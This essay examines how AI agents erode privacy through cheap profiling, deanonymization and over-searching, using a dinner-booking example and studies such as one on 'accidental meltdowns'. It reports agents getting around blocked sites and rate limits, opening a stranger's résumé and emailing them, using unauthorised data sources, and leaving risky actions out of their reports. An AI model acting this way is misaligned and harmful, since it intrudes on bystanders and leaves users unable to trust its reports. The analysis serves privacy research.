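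One reply is that some cases clearly cross the line even if its exact location is vague. In *Jones*, Alito wrote that the police had surely crossed it before the four-week mark, so the justices didn't need to locate it. Other supporters of the theory point out that judges apply vague standards all the time. Kerr answers that confidence in judges is no substitute for a rule. He has a point, since an officer has to know on the sixth day of tracking whether to get a warrant, and knowing that four weeks is too long doesn't settle that.

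A legislature could set a numerical limit. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin has drafted a statute with different requirements for surveillance that lasts, for example, more than 20 minutes or more than 48 hours. Kerr accepts that lawmakers can draw arbitrary lines and revise them later, and objects only to judges looking for such lines in the Constitution. A company that builds AI agents could likewise let an assistant keep no more than two facts about anyone its user doesn't know, and change the limit if it worked badly. But a count treats all facts alike, although a person's religion and illness together reveal more than ten of their opinions about restaurants.

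It may be better to measure what a collection reveals. *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, describes his work with two other computer scientists and a law professor on whether machine learning can give the mosaic theory a scientific basis and identify when a mosaic forms. Their article, *When Enough is Enough*, starts from the observation that comprehensive collections of innocuous data yield insights that the pieces don't. A rough threshold for identity doesn't require machine learning. A collection begins to single someone out when the expected number of other people who fit it falls below one. In the town of 10,000, that happens once someone knows the full date of birth, and in a city it takes more. Kerr's question therefore has an answer for identity, although the answer varies with the population. The threshold for inferred facts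 depends on which fact someone is trying to predict, so there would be many. Nobody seems to have a comparable measure for a picture of a life.

Kerr's own proposal is that if a technique threatens privacy, courts should treat every use of it as a search, however brief. Tokson (2020) noted in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* that lower courts were divided over the mosaic theory after *Carpenter*. In June 2026, the Supreme Court moved closer to Kerr's position in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). The police had used a warrant to get about two hours of a robbery suspect's location data from Google, and the government argued that obtaining so short a record could not be a search. The Court replied that it had never treated the Fourth Amendment as applying only once an intrusion "goes too far", and that the quantity of information makes no difference. According to NC Criminal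 Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the vote was six to three, and Alito, who had found four weeks of tracking too long in *Jones*, dissented partly because two hours was so short.

The law firm Stevens & Lee suggests in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* that the ruling may end the mosaic theory in practice. That seems likely for location records, since nobody has to count how many days the records cover any more. But the Court noted that the police could pick their two hours from an all-encompassing database, so the size of the collection still affected its reasoning.

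Kerr's approach suits records that are revealing even in small amounts. It is less useful for a collection like Judith's, because a rule against opening newsletters or local papers would be absurd. A developer could bar an agent from searching for a colleague's health or religion, which would require no counting, but the agent could still build a revealing file from facts that nobody had thought to bar.

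### Whether inference from public facts violates a right

A deeper objection is that none of this wrongs anyone. If Judith's district and the time of her church's services are public, a person who works out when she is away from home has only thought about public facts. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the classic defence of a view like this in 1975. She held that people who let others see a private picture give up their right that others not look at it, even if they only left it where a visitor could hardly avoid seeing it. By the same logic, they give up any claim over what the visitor infers from it. One can also argue that learning something is often an event that happens to a person rather than an act, so rights could at most restrict how people seek information and what they do with it.

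The charity Samaritans relied on similar reasoning in 2014, when it launched Radar, an app that scanned public tweets for signs of suicidal thoughts and alerted people who followed the author. It told users that because the tweets were public, "user privacy is not an issue". After an angry petition, Samaritans withdrew the app within nine days. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, use the case to argue against Thomson. They say that waiving a right is a deliberate act, so nobody can do it by accident. A person who sends a salacious email to the wrong address has not given the recipient permission to read it. People can accidentally make a duty impossible to fulfil, for example by quarrelling so loudly that a neighbour can't help hearing, but the neighbour should still not listen closely or repeat what they said.

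Rumbold and Wilson apply this to inference with the example of Annabel, an actress who puts her genetic code online to encourage donations to research. She doesn't realise it shows she has a rare disorder. A researcher works this out and tells the newspapers. Annabel meant to publish the code but not the diagnosis, so she has waived her right only over the code. Rumbold and Wilson accept the uncomfortable consequence that if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and set out to deduce her illness from her stories, he would infringe her right even if he told nobody.

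Rumbold and Wilson limit the claim in several ways, so it doesn't outlaw ordinary curiosity. People often can't help drawing a conclusion, and when they can't, they do nothing wrong. Judgements of character, such as whether someone is modest or wise, are not private information. An infringement may also be justified, as when a detective investigates a suspect or a brother tells the family that his sister has lost her job so that they can help her. The duty covers only information we have reason to think the person wanted to keep private, which would not normally include their eye colour.

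The argument against accidental waiver seems right, and it fits AI agents better than party guests. A guest can't help noticing things, and a language model may not be able to avoid every association. But running another search and writing the conclusion into a note are separate steps that a developer can prevent. On this account, an agent that worked out Judith's Saturday routine would infringe her right.

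The account gives less protection to the facts that Judith published deliberately. She wrote about her coeliac disease for anyone who might sponsor her, so by Rumbold and Wilson's reasoning she has waived her right over that fact. If she had deliberately published all four facts in four different places, their theory would protect whatever an agent inferred from them, but it would not clearly protect the file that collects them. One could extend the theory by saying that someone who tells different things to different audiences has not intentionally published the whole. That would fit the interest on which they base the right, which is people's need for reasonable control over which side of themselves they show to whom, an idea they take from the philosopher Andrei Marmor. But it would also suggest that a scrapbook of a friend's press cuttings might violate the right, unless the collection's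 size or purpose made a difference.

It can also be hard to know what someone wanted to keep private. Rumbold and Wilson give the example of a photograph of a married Orthodox Jewish woman with her hair uncovered. She may consider it very private, while a neighbour in an English village may not. They conclude that people should allow for the chance that someone belongs to a minority with different norms, and should look for clues in the person's other behaviour. An agent that searched for such clues would have to learn more about Judith's religion and habits to decide what to leave alone. It would do better to assume that she wouldn't want a stranger's conclusions about her health, faith or movements written down.

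## Practical obscurity and the falling cost of investigation

Judith's religion, illness, partner and district were on public pages long before Owen's assistant searched for them, yet no colleague had put them together. Hardly anyone booking a table would spend an afternoon reading church newsletters. People have practical obscurity when information about them is available but takes a lot of work to find and connect.

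The Society of American Archivists traces the term "practical obscurity" to the rap-sheet decision on which Judge Ginsburg relied, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). The FBI compiled criminal records on millions of people from information sent by local, state and federal police, according to FIRE's *United States Department of Justice et al. v. Reporters Committee*. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a journalists' association, asked for the records of several brothers whose family company a Pennsylvania commission had linked to organised crime. According to the association, the FBI released the files of brothers who had died but withheld the file of the last one living.

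The Supreme Court sided with the FBI, reasoning that nobody would have needed to sue for the file's contents if they had been freely available. In *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, Schulz explains the idea that details in court records can be so hard to locate that a person has a privacy interest in keeping a compilation of them from the public.

The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog and the information scientist Frederic Stutzman applied the idea to the internet in *The Case for Online Obscurity* (2013). They argued that online information is obscure if it lacks at least one of four things: visibility to search engines, unprotected access, a link to an identifiable person, and enough clarity for a reader to understand it. A password or other access protection keeps people out, while the other three kinds of obscurity mostly make them do more work.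 In Owen's case, that work meant finding the right search terms, establishing that two pages concerned the same Judith, and knowing that many Adventists eat no meat, all of which his assistant did in a few steps.

Obscurity protects a fact only while finding it takes more effort than it is worth to anyone who might look. Making the search easier therefore exposes people even when nothing new about them has been published. Secrecy does not have this weakness, because a document in a locked drawer stays out of reach however easy it becomes to search and read what is public.

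### What a dossier costs

Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, measured how far the cost has fallen. They built an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online, and tested it on consenting volunteers. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, the agent investigated about 140 people, 89 of whom read and assessed their whole dossier. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100.

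The volunteers who read their dossiers rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80% came across at least one fact they considered extremely hard to find, and 27% saw serious potential for harm. One dossier revealed an affair. Another gave the home address of a volunteer who believed it wasn't on any website. A third described the disappearance of a volunteer's father, which the volunteer called "something most of my friends don't know about me".

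The readers' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce something comparable. They were guessing about someone else's job, so a contest with three professional investigators provides better evidence. The Russian press report *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026) describes the contest, in which the investigators and the agent had to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers, covering matters such as family, relationships and where they lived. The investigators charged an average of $72 an hour and could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI services.

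| | Average cost per investigation | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators, after about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, on a small budget | $16 | 55% |
| Agent, on a larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The agent matched the investigators at about one eighteenth of the cost and answered 15 questions that none of them had answered. But seven people is a small sample, and the investigators couldn't interview witnesses or visit places, as they might in an ordinary case. The contest does show that agents do desk research far more cheaply than professionals. That is enough to undermine practical obscurity, because desk research could always have found the newsletter and the fundraising page.

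The dossiers also contained mistakes. Some 97% of readers found at least one, although a detailed check of 20 volunteers' dossiers found only about 3% of claims to be false and another 2% impossible to settle. These figures are compatible, because a long dossier has many chances to go wrong. If each claim had an independent 3% chance of being false, the probability that a dossier of *n* claims contained no false claim would be

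0.97^n

which falls to about 3% when *n* is 115. One mistake was harmless: the agent took a Facebook page for a family's cat to be a volunteer's sister. Another dossier wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. By the same arithmetic, a note with four facts, like the one about Judith, would contain a falsehood about 11% of the time. The real figure could well be higher, since the dossier agent compared sources to test its conclusions and an agent booking a dinner has less reason to.

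People can do little to make investigating them expensive again. 爱范儿 describes a small test in which the researchers planted false details about one volunteer online, including an invented girlfriend. The agent noted in its dossier that the volunteer seemed to be obscuring things on purpose. Only the false detail about the girlfriend had any effect, raising the agent's spending by just 5%.

爱范儿 reports that 42% of the volunteers thought an AI assistant should usually refuse when someone asks for a profile and 14% thought it should usually help, which leaves 44% who chose neither. The volunteers had agreed to let an agent investigate them, so they may be more relaxed about profiling than most people, but they had also just read what the agent found, which probably made them more wary.

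### Pseudonyms and cheap profiles

Several of the same researchers had already studied pseudonymous accounts, whose owners rely on obscurity more than Judith does. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tested whether language models could link such accounts to real names or to the same person's other accounts. In the best result, the system correctly matched 68% of the accounts, and nine in ten of its guesses were right (68% recall at 90% precision). The best method without a language model matched almost none at that precision.

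In a separate test on the open web, an agent identified 226 of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News for $1 to $4 each. The researchers argue that the models used the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, and that the difference is the cost.

These numbers probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The Hacker News users had originally linked their accounts to their real names, and the researchers removed the links for the test. As Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, such people may never have cared much about anonymity, which makes them easier to find. In most of the matching tests, every account also had a true match among the candidates. If only 100 of 1,000 accounts had one, the system would correctly match 68 of them at the same recall. If it also guessed wrongly as often as before, for about 7.6% of all accounts, it would produce about 76 false matches,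 and more than half of its identifications would be wrong.

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Judith's situation, because its agent starts with little more than a person's full name and affiliation, which Owen's assistant found in Judith's email signature. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that the agent built profiles with over 90% factual accuracy within ten minutes, for less than $3 per person. They also observe that those who publish the information it uses usually mean no harm, and give the example of a university newsletter that announces scholarship winners. The editors in Utrecht did much the same when they thanked Judith for the lunches.

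*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests AutoProfiler, a system that reads a pseudonymous user's posts and infers details such as occupation, health and relationships. It worked more than 120 times faster than human profilers and cost a fiftieth as much, without searching the web. The Reddit test used GPT-4, a model several generations old by 2026, so the result is better evidence of how long this has been possible than of what current agents can do.

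The savings matter most when someone profiles many people. At 30 hours each and $72 an hour, dossiers on all 200 people in the Utrecht office would cost $432,000. At $100 each they would cost $20,000, and at $3 each, $600. A company that would never have considered spending $432,000 might spend $600 without holding a meeting, though the $3 profile is surely less detailed than the $100 dossier.

### Whether obscurity had already ended

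AI agents would have little effect on practical obscurity if data brokers and search engines had already ended it. In 1999 Scott McNealy, the chief executive of Sun Microsystems, said that people had "zero privacy anyway", and plenty has happened since to support that view. Data brokers assemble detailed profiles of consumers, and face-search services index photographs from across the web. By 2014 search engines had weakened obscurity enough for the EU's highest court to order Google to delist an old newspaper notice about a man's debt.

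The contest with the investigators is good evidence against this. They had access to paid databases and still needed about four hours to answer little more than half the questions. If everything had already been for sale, each answer would have taken little more than a database query. The volunteers' surprise at their dossiers is weaker evidence, because people may not know what brokers hold about them.

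Brokers and search engines also leave much of the work of profiling someone undone. A broker has good reason to record addresses, incomes and purchases, which it can sell in bulk, but little reason to record who ran the vegetarian lunches at a church. A search engine can find the church's newsletter, but someone still has to open it, understand what it implies and check that it concerns the right person. Paleka and colleagues similarly note that earlier ways of profiling people relied on specialised data and tools or on substantial human work.

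The objection is right about some facts, however. Antipov writes that the dossier agent's sources included commercial databases and services that search old leaks, so it owes part of its success to the companies that compiled them. The two industries are also converging. In *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, Lacsina reported in September 2026 that Clearview, a facial recognition company, was testing a tool that uses a face match to search for the person's employer, address and online accounts. An address that a broker was already selling had stopped being obscure before agents arrived. Agents have instead made it easy to read scattered prose about people whom nobody had a commercial reason to profile, and most of what Owen's assistant found about Judith was of that kind.

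### When effort no longer protects people

The researchers in all four studies told their systems to profile or identify people, so the results show what agents can assemble but not how often they do so unasked. Booking a dinner requires far less searching than compiling a $100 dossier, so most incidental profiles are probably much thinner. But *Profiling for Pennies* suggests that an agent can compile a fairly accurate profile from a name and an employer in ten minutes.

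The fall in cost also applies to agents doing other tasks, and it removes evidence of intent as well as a deterrent. When a profile took hours of work, its existence was a sign that somebody had wanted it. A client who paid an investigator $284 had decided that the answers were worth the money, and someone who objected could ask the client why. Nobody had to decide whether Judith's profile was worth having, because it took none of Owen's time and hardly any of his money. A human assistant might have stopped at the first page that mentioned gluten, if only out of boredom, which would have protected her as well as any principle, but an AI agent has no such reason to stop.

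Restraint also has to come early, because obscurity is hard to restore once personal information has spread and people can find it without investigating. The trade publication CyberScoop reported in 2026 that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had revealed the legal name and address of an adult film actress who had used a stage name since 2012. She said other AI tools had since spread her information all over the internet.

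The Reporters Committee case was about a file the FBI had already compiled. The surviving brother could no longer rely on the trouble of visiting courthouses to protect his privacy, only on the FBI's refusal to release the file. Judith is in a similar position with Owen's assistant, except that the assistant hasn't compiled a file when the task begins and can still choose not to open the next page.

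## Why ordinary tasks lead agents to gather more than they need

For an agent that weighs only its user's interests, opening the next page is nearly always rational. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces the idea to earlier writers, including the philosopher Janina Hosiasson in 1931 and the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954. Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note published sixty years after his death, also contains a proof.

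### What a look is worth

Leaving aside Judith's coeliac disease, suppose Owen's assistant has to choose between a steakhouse and a vegetarian restaurant. The steakhouse is worth 10 if she eats meat and 0 if she doesn't. The vegetarian restaurant is worth 6 either way. The assistant estimates a 0.7 chance that she eats meat.

If it books without looking, the steakhouse has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, which beats 6, so it books the steakhouse. If it can first find out for certain what Judith eats, it will pick the steakhouse when she eats meat and the vegetarian restaurant when she doesn't, and the expected value is

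0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8

Looking is therefore worth 1.8, and the assistant should look unless doing so carries a cost above that.

Good's theorem covers any number of choices and findings. Write A_j for the available choices, E_k for the possible findings, P(E_k) for their probabilities, and EU(A_j | E_k) for the expected value of a choice given a finding. Then

max_j Σ_k P(E_k) EU(A_j | E_k) ≤ Σ_k P(E_k) max_j EU(A_j | E_k)

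The left side is how well the agent can expect to do if it chooses before it knows the finding, and the right side is how well it can expect to do if it chooses afterward. Looking can't make the expected result worse, because the agent could still make the same choice whatever it finds. If one choice is best for every possible finding, the two sides are equal and the evidence is worth nothing.

Pieter's name is evidence of that kind. It could not change the choice of restaurant, so its value is exactly 0. Under the theorem, the assistant has no reason to look for the name, but also no reason to avoid looking if looking is free.

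A clue can also leave the assistant with almost as much reason to keep searching as it had before. Suppose the church newsletter reveals Judith's religion and lowers the chance that she eats meat from 0.7 to 0.4. The vegetarian restaurant is now the better choice without more information, with a value of 6. Knowing for certain whether she eats meat would raise the expected value to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6, so another look is worth 1.6, nearly as much as at the start.

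All of this assumes that gathering the evidence has no real downside. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes Good's condition that the cost of collecting and using evidence, "although positive, can be ignored". A search takes Owen almost no effort, but it intrudes on Judith, and nobody has told the assistant how much that matters to her. On the scale above, taking someone who eats no meat to a steakhouse is 10 points worse than taking someone who does, and an intrusion about a fifth as bad as that would be enough to make the search a mistake.

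Asking Judith would also yield 8.8, without the intrusion. But she might not reply until tomorrow, so an agent that tries to avoid delay but not intrusion will prefer to search.

Savage thought it almost obvious that information can't hurt, because a person is "free to ignore the observation". Owen can disregard whatever his assistant finds, but that doesn't protect Judith, because the note and the trace preserve the information whether or not anyone acts on it.

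The theorem also has exceptions in which the information harms the person who receives it. Wheeler describes a game, due to the economist Martin Osborne, in which a player does worse with information because her opponent knows she has it and plays differently. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the simpler case of a reader who spoils a crime novel by learning who the villain is before choosing it. Information could spoil the dinner too, because Judith might enjoy even the best restaurant less if she discovered that Owen's assistant had looked her up. An agent could allow for that only if it expected her to find out, and Owen's two-line message makes that unlikely.

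### Searching past the answer

Good's theorem describes an ideal agent. Language models don't do these calculations before each search, and real agents seem to search more than the theorem would justify.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, allowed OpenAI's o4-mini up to 19 rounds of searches per question. Its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at around seven rounds and then levelled off, while its resource use kept rising. They point out that training often rewards only the final outcome, which encourages models to reason at greater length. Such a reward doesn't penalize an unnecessary search unless it makes the answer worse. Their measure of waste counts each search as equal to 500 generated tokens (the word fragments in which models write), but doesn't account for what a search exposes about anyone.

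Searching also made the models less likely to recognise questions that they shouldn't have answered without clarification, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the American state. Averaged over nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the models held back from answering only 22.0% of underspecified questions, down from 27.7% without search. Owen's request was also underspecified. It lacked a fact that Judith could have supplied in one line, and an agent with a search tool may be less inclined to ask for it.

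Those models are dated, but some newer ones have similar trouble stopping. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) altered a search tool to return paragraphs on unrelated topics. The agents called these results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and stopped to answer only one. When the surrounding software forced it to answer, it got 114 right, so in about 40% of cases it had been searching for an answer it could already have given. A stopping rule in the instructions helped only partly. Only Claude Sonnet 5 showed some tendency to stop based on the evidence without being prompted to.

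*Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports an average of 3.47 steps on a set of questions, many of which need only two retrievals, and the extra steps often brought in irrelevant documents. These were general-knowledge questions, so the extra searches harmed nobody. But if a question is about a person, many of the irrelevant documents will also be about that person.

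### How a single task turns into a profile

An agent that finds a fact about "Judith" has to confirm that it has the right Judith. To do this, it needs facts that distinguish her from other people with the same name, and those facts also identify her. In one example, an assistant working on a task about food opened a local paper's report on a charity run only to check a match, and learned which district Judith lives in.

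This checking can take far more searching than the original question. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) describes an agent that had to tell a Greek diplomat, Christos P. Panagopoulos, from a physicist of the same name. It ran 20 rounds of searches, which returned 245 results, and identified the diplomat by his middle initial, birthplace, legal education and career. The agent's task was to write a biography, so it needed most of those facts anyway. An agent that made the same checks to book a dinner would have no use for them once it had identified the right person, and it would also have read about an unrelated physicist.

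Skipping the check would be worse for everyone if the agent then attributed one woman's illness to another. But the agent can sometimes get the answer from its user. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that compiles the public work of experts, makes one web search and one model call to see whether a name is ambiguous, and then asks the user to pick the right person. Owen knows which Judith is coming to dinner, although he may not know whether she is the one on the fundraising page.

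Agents also gather more than they need when they use broad queries. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) found that when models change a failed search query, they often add a list of possibilities instead of targeting the missing information. Claude, looking for the release year of something called "Desertion", followed its first query with one that added "book film movie 2024 2023 2022 2021". The equivalent for Judith would be her name followed by "vegetarian vegan halal kosher allergy", which would be an efficient way to find out what she eats but would also search for her religion and medical history.

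Even a precise query returns whole pages, so the search about allergies also turned up Pieter's name. Narrower permissions would limit this, but *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that they are hard to set because nobody knows at the start exactly what data an agent will need. Owen, for example, could hardly have decided in advance whether to allow the newsletter.

Finally, when an agent hits an obstacle, such as a moved page or a locked file, it may look for another way to finish the task. An empty field on a form can have the same effect. Agents may fill it from sources the user never authorised, a failure that *GapLeak* (2026) studies. While preparing *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha and colleagues asked an agent for a text file on a researcher's website, but the file didn't exist. The agent found the researcher's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store their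 work, and read every text file in it. One contained a well-known set of test questions for AI safety, including requests for help with a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account running the agent, and the university's administration and campus security eventually became involved.

### What agents do after an error

The most detailed evidence on this last route comes from the study that followed, in May 2026. Jha and colleagues use the term "accidental meltdown" for unsafe or harmful behaviour that follows an ordinary error, when nobody is trying to mislead the agent. They ran agents in a software container that imitates seven kinds of error, four on the agent's own computer and three on the web.

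The requests were harmless, such as summarising a file or analysing the data at a web address. For the missing-page runs, the researchers served copies of the home pages of ten randomly chosen authors from NeurIPS, a large AI conference, from inside the container. The agent could still reach the rest of the internet. The address in each request included the author's name, so when the page failed to load, the agent could still search for the name.

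The study tested four agent systems: OpenAI's Codex, Magentic-One, the HAL Generalist Agent and Claw Code. They ran on eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, though not every system ran on every model. A pilot of 80 runs added Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

Of the 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (65%) included at least one behaviour of medium or high severity, and those runs averaged two such behaviours each. The agents' final messages mentioned only about half of these behaviours. Some of the unmentioned ones were plans or failed attempts, but agents also left out 41% of the behaviours they carried out successfully.

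The rate varied a great deal with the error. These are the figures without the pilot:

| Error | Runs | Runs with a medium- or high-severity behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Website refuses because of too many requests | 180 | 91.7% |
| Protected local file | 180 | 89.4% |
| Missing local file | 180 | 80.6% |
| No permission to read a local file | 180 | 80.0% |
| Missing web page | 840 | 69.5% |
| Web page that loads only in part | 180 | 14.4% |
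| Missing software component | 180 | 10.6% |

A language model labelled the behaviours, using a codebook the researchers had developed over several rounds of review. When they audited 60 runs by hand, they changed none of its categories. On a set of 260 behaviours, experts agreed with the model about the kind of behaviour in 96.5% of cases and about its severity in 89.2%. A second model agreed with the first on whether a run contained a meltdown in only 82% of 150 runs, so a different labeller might have produced a total somewhat above or below 65%.

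The researchers also applied the method to 406 successful runs without errors and found one medium-severity behaviour and no high-severity ones. This is good evidence that the errors caused the difference between these runs and the runs with errors. It is weaker evidence that agents collect nothing unnecessary when no errors occur, because none of these tasks required the agent to learn about a person, and the codebook has no category for reading more of a page than the task needs.

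### Searching for a file and collecting facts about its owner

Two of the study's 13 categories are most relevant to profiles. Web reconnaissance means systematically probing websites, archives and code repositories for a missing resource or another copy of it. Scraped data disclosure means showing the user personal details from such sources that were not part of the task. Jha and colleagues tested GPT-5 more than any other model, and in its runs they counted 176 instances of web reconnaissance at medium or high severity and 20 of scraped data disclosure.

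The agents may have gathered personal data more than 20 times, because the disclosure category counts only what an agent showed to the user. If an agent read a résumé without mentioning it, the run might count as reconnaissance, but the résumé would not appear in the figures. Contact details that an agent showed only to its user usually rate as low severity, which also keeps them out of the 20. If the agent collected the details to write to someone, they belong under third-party outreach, which has 192 instances.

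The 176 isn't a count of profiles either, since an agent can search a dozen archives for a dataset without learning anything about its owner. The most important figure for incidental profiles is the number of runs that left personal data about a bystander in the agent's working context. The study doesn't report that number, though it must be recoverable from the traces.

The software around the model made a large difference to how widely agents searched. All the agents ran GPT-5, but the HAL Generalist Agent accounted for 94 of the 176 instances of web reconnaissance and 15 of the 20 disclosures, while Claw Code had no web reconnaissance at medium or high severity.

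An agent searching for a file can end up gathering information about a person. In one run, a user asked Magentic-One, running on GPT-5, to analyse a dataset at a web address and report the main points. The site kept refusing the request because it had received too many requests. The agent tried again, looked in a public archive and on search engines, and then used an outside service to get around the refusal and explore the rest of the site. It didn't find a dataset, but it found the site owner's résumé and opened it in case it needed a contact. The résumé contained an email address and led to the owner's GitHub and LinkedIn pages.

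The agent then emailed the owner to ask for the dataset or another link to it. The mail tool was simulated, so nobody received the message, but the agent's software reported it as sent. Afterwards, the agent kept searching the owner's GitHub account for the file until the run ended.

The profile was thin. Most of it came from one document that the owner had written for strangers to read, and a recruiter would have collected more. But it described an identifiable person, the task didn't require it, and the agent used it to contact someone. Each step could have led to the dataset, so an agent that gave no weight to intrusion would have had a reason to take every step.

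### Stronger models and longer searches

Five of the 13 behaviours, including web reconnaissance, became more common with each newer OpenAI model from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and with each larger version of GPT-5.4. Scraped data disclosure was not among the five. Jha and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more creative in getting past obstacles. Making GPT-5 reason for longer did not reduce meltdowns.

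The trend rests on one company's models and, for most combinations of model and agent system, on only 84 runs with errors. It is still unlikely to be pure chance. If the six models' results fell in a random order, a given behaviour would fit both patterns about one time in 72, so about 0.2 of the 13 behaviours would be expected to fit, and five did. The five are related, however, because a single long search can produce several at once. All of these models had successors by late 2026, and the study can't show whether the trend continued.

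Runs with meltdowns were also longer than runs in which an agent met an error without melting down. That may only mean that a longer run has more chances to go wrong. (Capping the number of steps prevented some meltdowns, but at a heavy cost to useful work.)

Jha and colleagues call their results a lower bound because real errors are more varied and can accumulate. This is fair for the range of things agents might do, but not for how often they do them, because every one of the 2,000 runs contained an error and nobody knows how many everyday tasks do. The total also depends on the mix of errors in the table. A study with more half-loaded pages and fewer missing ones would have produced a lower figure.

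A more basic objection is that users want persistence. A missing page has often just moved, and most people would be annoyed by an assistant that gave up at the first error message. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about search tools, where an agent that leaves after one useless result misses whatever it would have found when the tool recovered. Some of what counts as web reconnaissance, such as checking a public archive, is what a good librarian would do.

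This is a strong defence of looking for the file but a much weaker one of opening the résumé, because the user wanted an analysis of some data and had shown no interest in who owned the website. The pilot with Claude Code gives some idea of what happens when users explicitly demand persistence. Half of its runs used a mode in which the agent keeps going until it reaches a stated goal. With this mode, behaviours of medium or high severity rose from 39 to 52, and web reconnaissance, which had been rare or absent, appeared. In one of these runs, the agent had stopped and recorded that the site was blocked, but the mode prompted it to continue and it found a way around the block.

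A user who turns on such a mode has agreed to some extra searching, but can't agree to it on behalf of the person whose résumé turns up. Users also can't easily decide how much persistence they want when the agent's report omits about half of what that persistence leads to.

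## What a task requires an agent to know

The agent that opened a website owner's résumé while looking for a dataset clearly read more than its task needed. Most cases are less clear, and judging them requires a definition of need.

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a removal test, under which a fact is necessary only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it. Facts that merely confirm an answer or add background don't count. In one of the paper's cases, a user asks for a scholarship report in a Word file, and a spreadsheet with the same name also records the applicant's psychiatric treatment. The agent can complete the task without the spreadsheet, so it doesn't need those details.

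### Indispensable, helpful or possibly useful

People often use "necessary" more loosely than that. They may mean that the task fails without the fact, that the fact improves the result, or only that it might prove useful. Let F be the facts an agent has, F \ {f} the same facts without f, and v_T(F) the expected value of the result when the agent does task T with F. Then f is

- indispensable if the agent can complete the present task with F but not with F \ {f};
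- helpful if v_T(F) > v_T(F \ {f}) for the present task T;
- possibly useful if v_T(F) > v_T(F \ {f}) for some task T that the user might set now or later.

Each standard admits everything the stricter ones admit, as the dinner for Judith shows.

| Fact about Judith | Indispensable | Helpful | Possibly useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| She eats no meat or gluten | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She has coeliac disease | No | Yes, because the kitchen must avoid even traces of gluten | Yes |
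| She is an Adventist | No | Slightly, because many Adventists avoid alcohol and might dislike a wine bar | Yes |
| The newspaper caption names her employer | No | Yes, because it confirms that the assistant has the right Judith | Yes |
| Her partner is called Pieter | No | No | Yes, if he comes along next time |
| She lives in a certain district of Utrecht | No | No | Yes, if Owen ever sends her flowers |

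Almost any fact meets the standard in the last column, because someone can imagine a later task that would use it. Owen's assistant relied on this standard when it saved a note for Judith's next visit. Good's theorem corresponds to the middle standard, since under the theorem any fact that could change a choice has value.

The strict standard has its own problem when either of two facts would be enough. Suppose the assistant knows that Judith eats no gluten and that she has coeliac disease. It needs only one of these facts, so a test that removes one fact at a time would call both unnecessary, even though the assistant couldn't do the task if both were removed. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by allowing several minimal sets of facts, each sufficient for the task. But a set that contains the diagnosis can be just as minimal as one that contains only "no gluten", and the removal test gives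 no reason to prefer the less revealing set.

*ToolMinimize* (2026) comes closer to giving a reason, because it also considers how precise a fact needs to be. In one test, a user asked about the weather near a doctor's office. The weather service needed only the city, but the agent sent it the clinic's street address and the words "cardiology appointment at 2pm". In 10 of 20 everyday requests, all three models tested passed on something unnecessary. The same reasoning favours sending "no gluten, not even traces" rather than the diagnosis behind it.

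A user may also want to share more than the task needs. *AgentRaft* (2026) therefore counts data as over-exposed only if the user didn't explicitly mean to send it and the task didn't require it. If Owen told his assistant to mention coeliac disease to the restaurant, that detail wouldn't count as over-exposed. Judith, who has the disease, could still object because the decision to share it was Owen's.

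### Authorised and reachable sources

An agent can get even a fact it needs for a task from a source it isn't allowed to use. A task's authorised scope is the set of sources the agent may use for it, and its reachable scope is the set of all sources the agent can technically open. A shopper who wants to return a product might give an agent the item's name, the purchase date and the reason for the return. If the shopper is logged in, the agent can also open the order history, the billing records and the address book.

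*GapLeak* puts this difference into a formal model. L is the set of sources the user provides for the task, and H is a separate set of more sensitive sources that the user didn't provide but the agent can open. The authorised scope is L and the reachable scope is L ∪ H. A website then asks for a field g, such as an order number, for which

g ∉ L and g ∈ H

The model also includes Π(T, W), the minimum set of fields that task T requires on website W. A field belongs to Π if an honest version of the form makes it mandatory or if the task can't succeed without it. The researchers fixed this set before running any agents, and it excludes every optional field.

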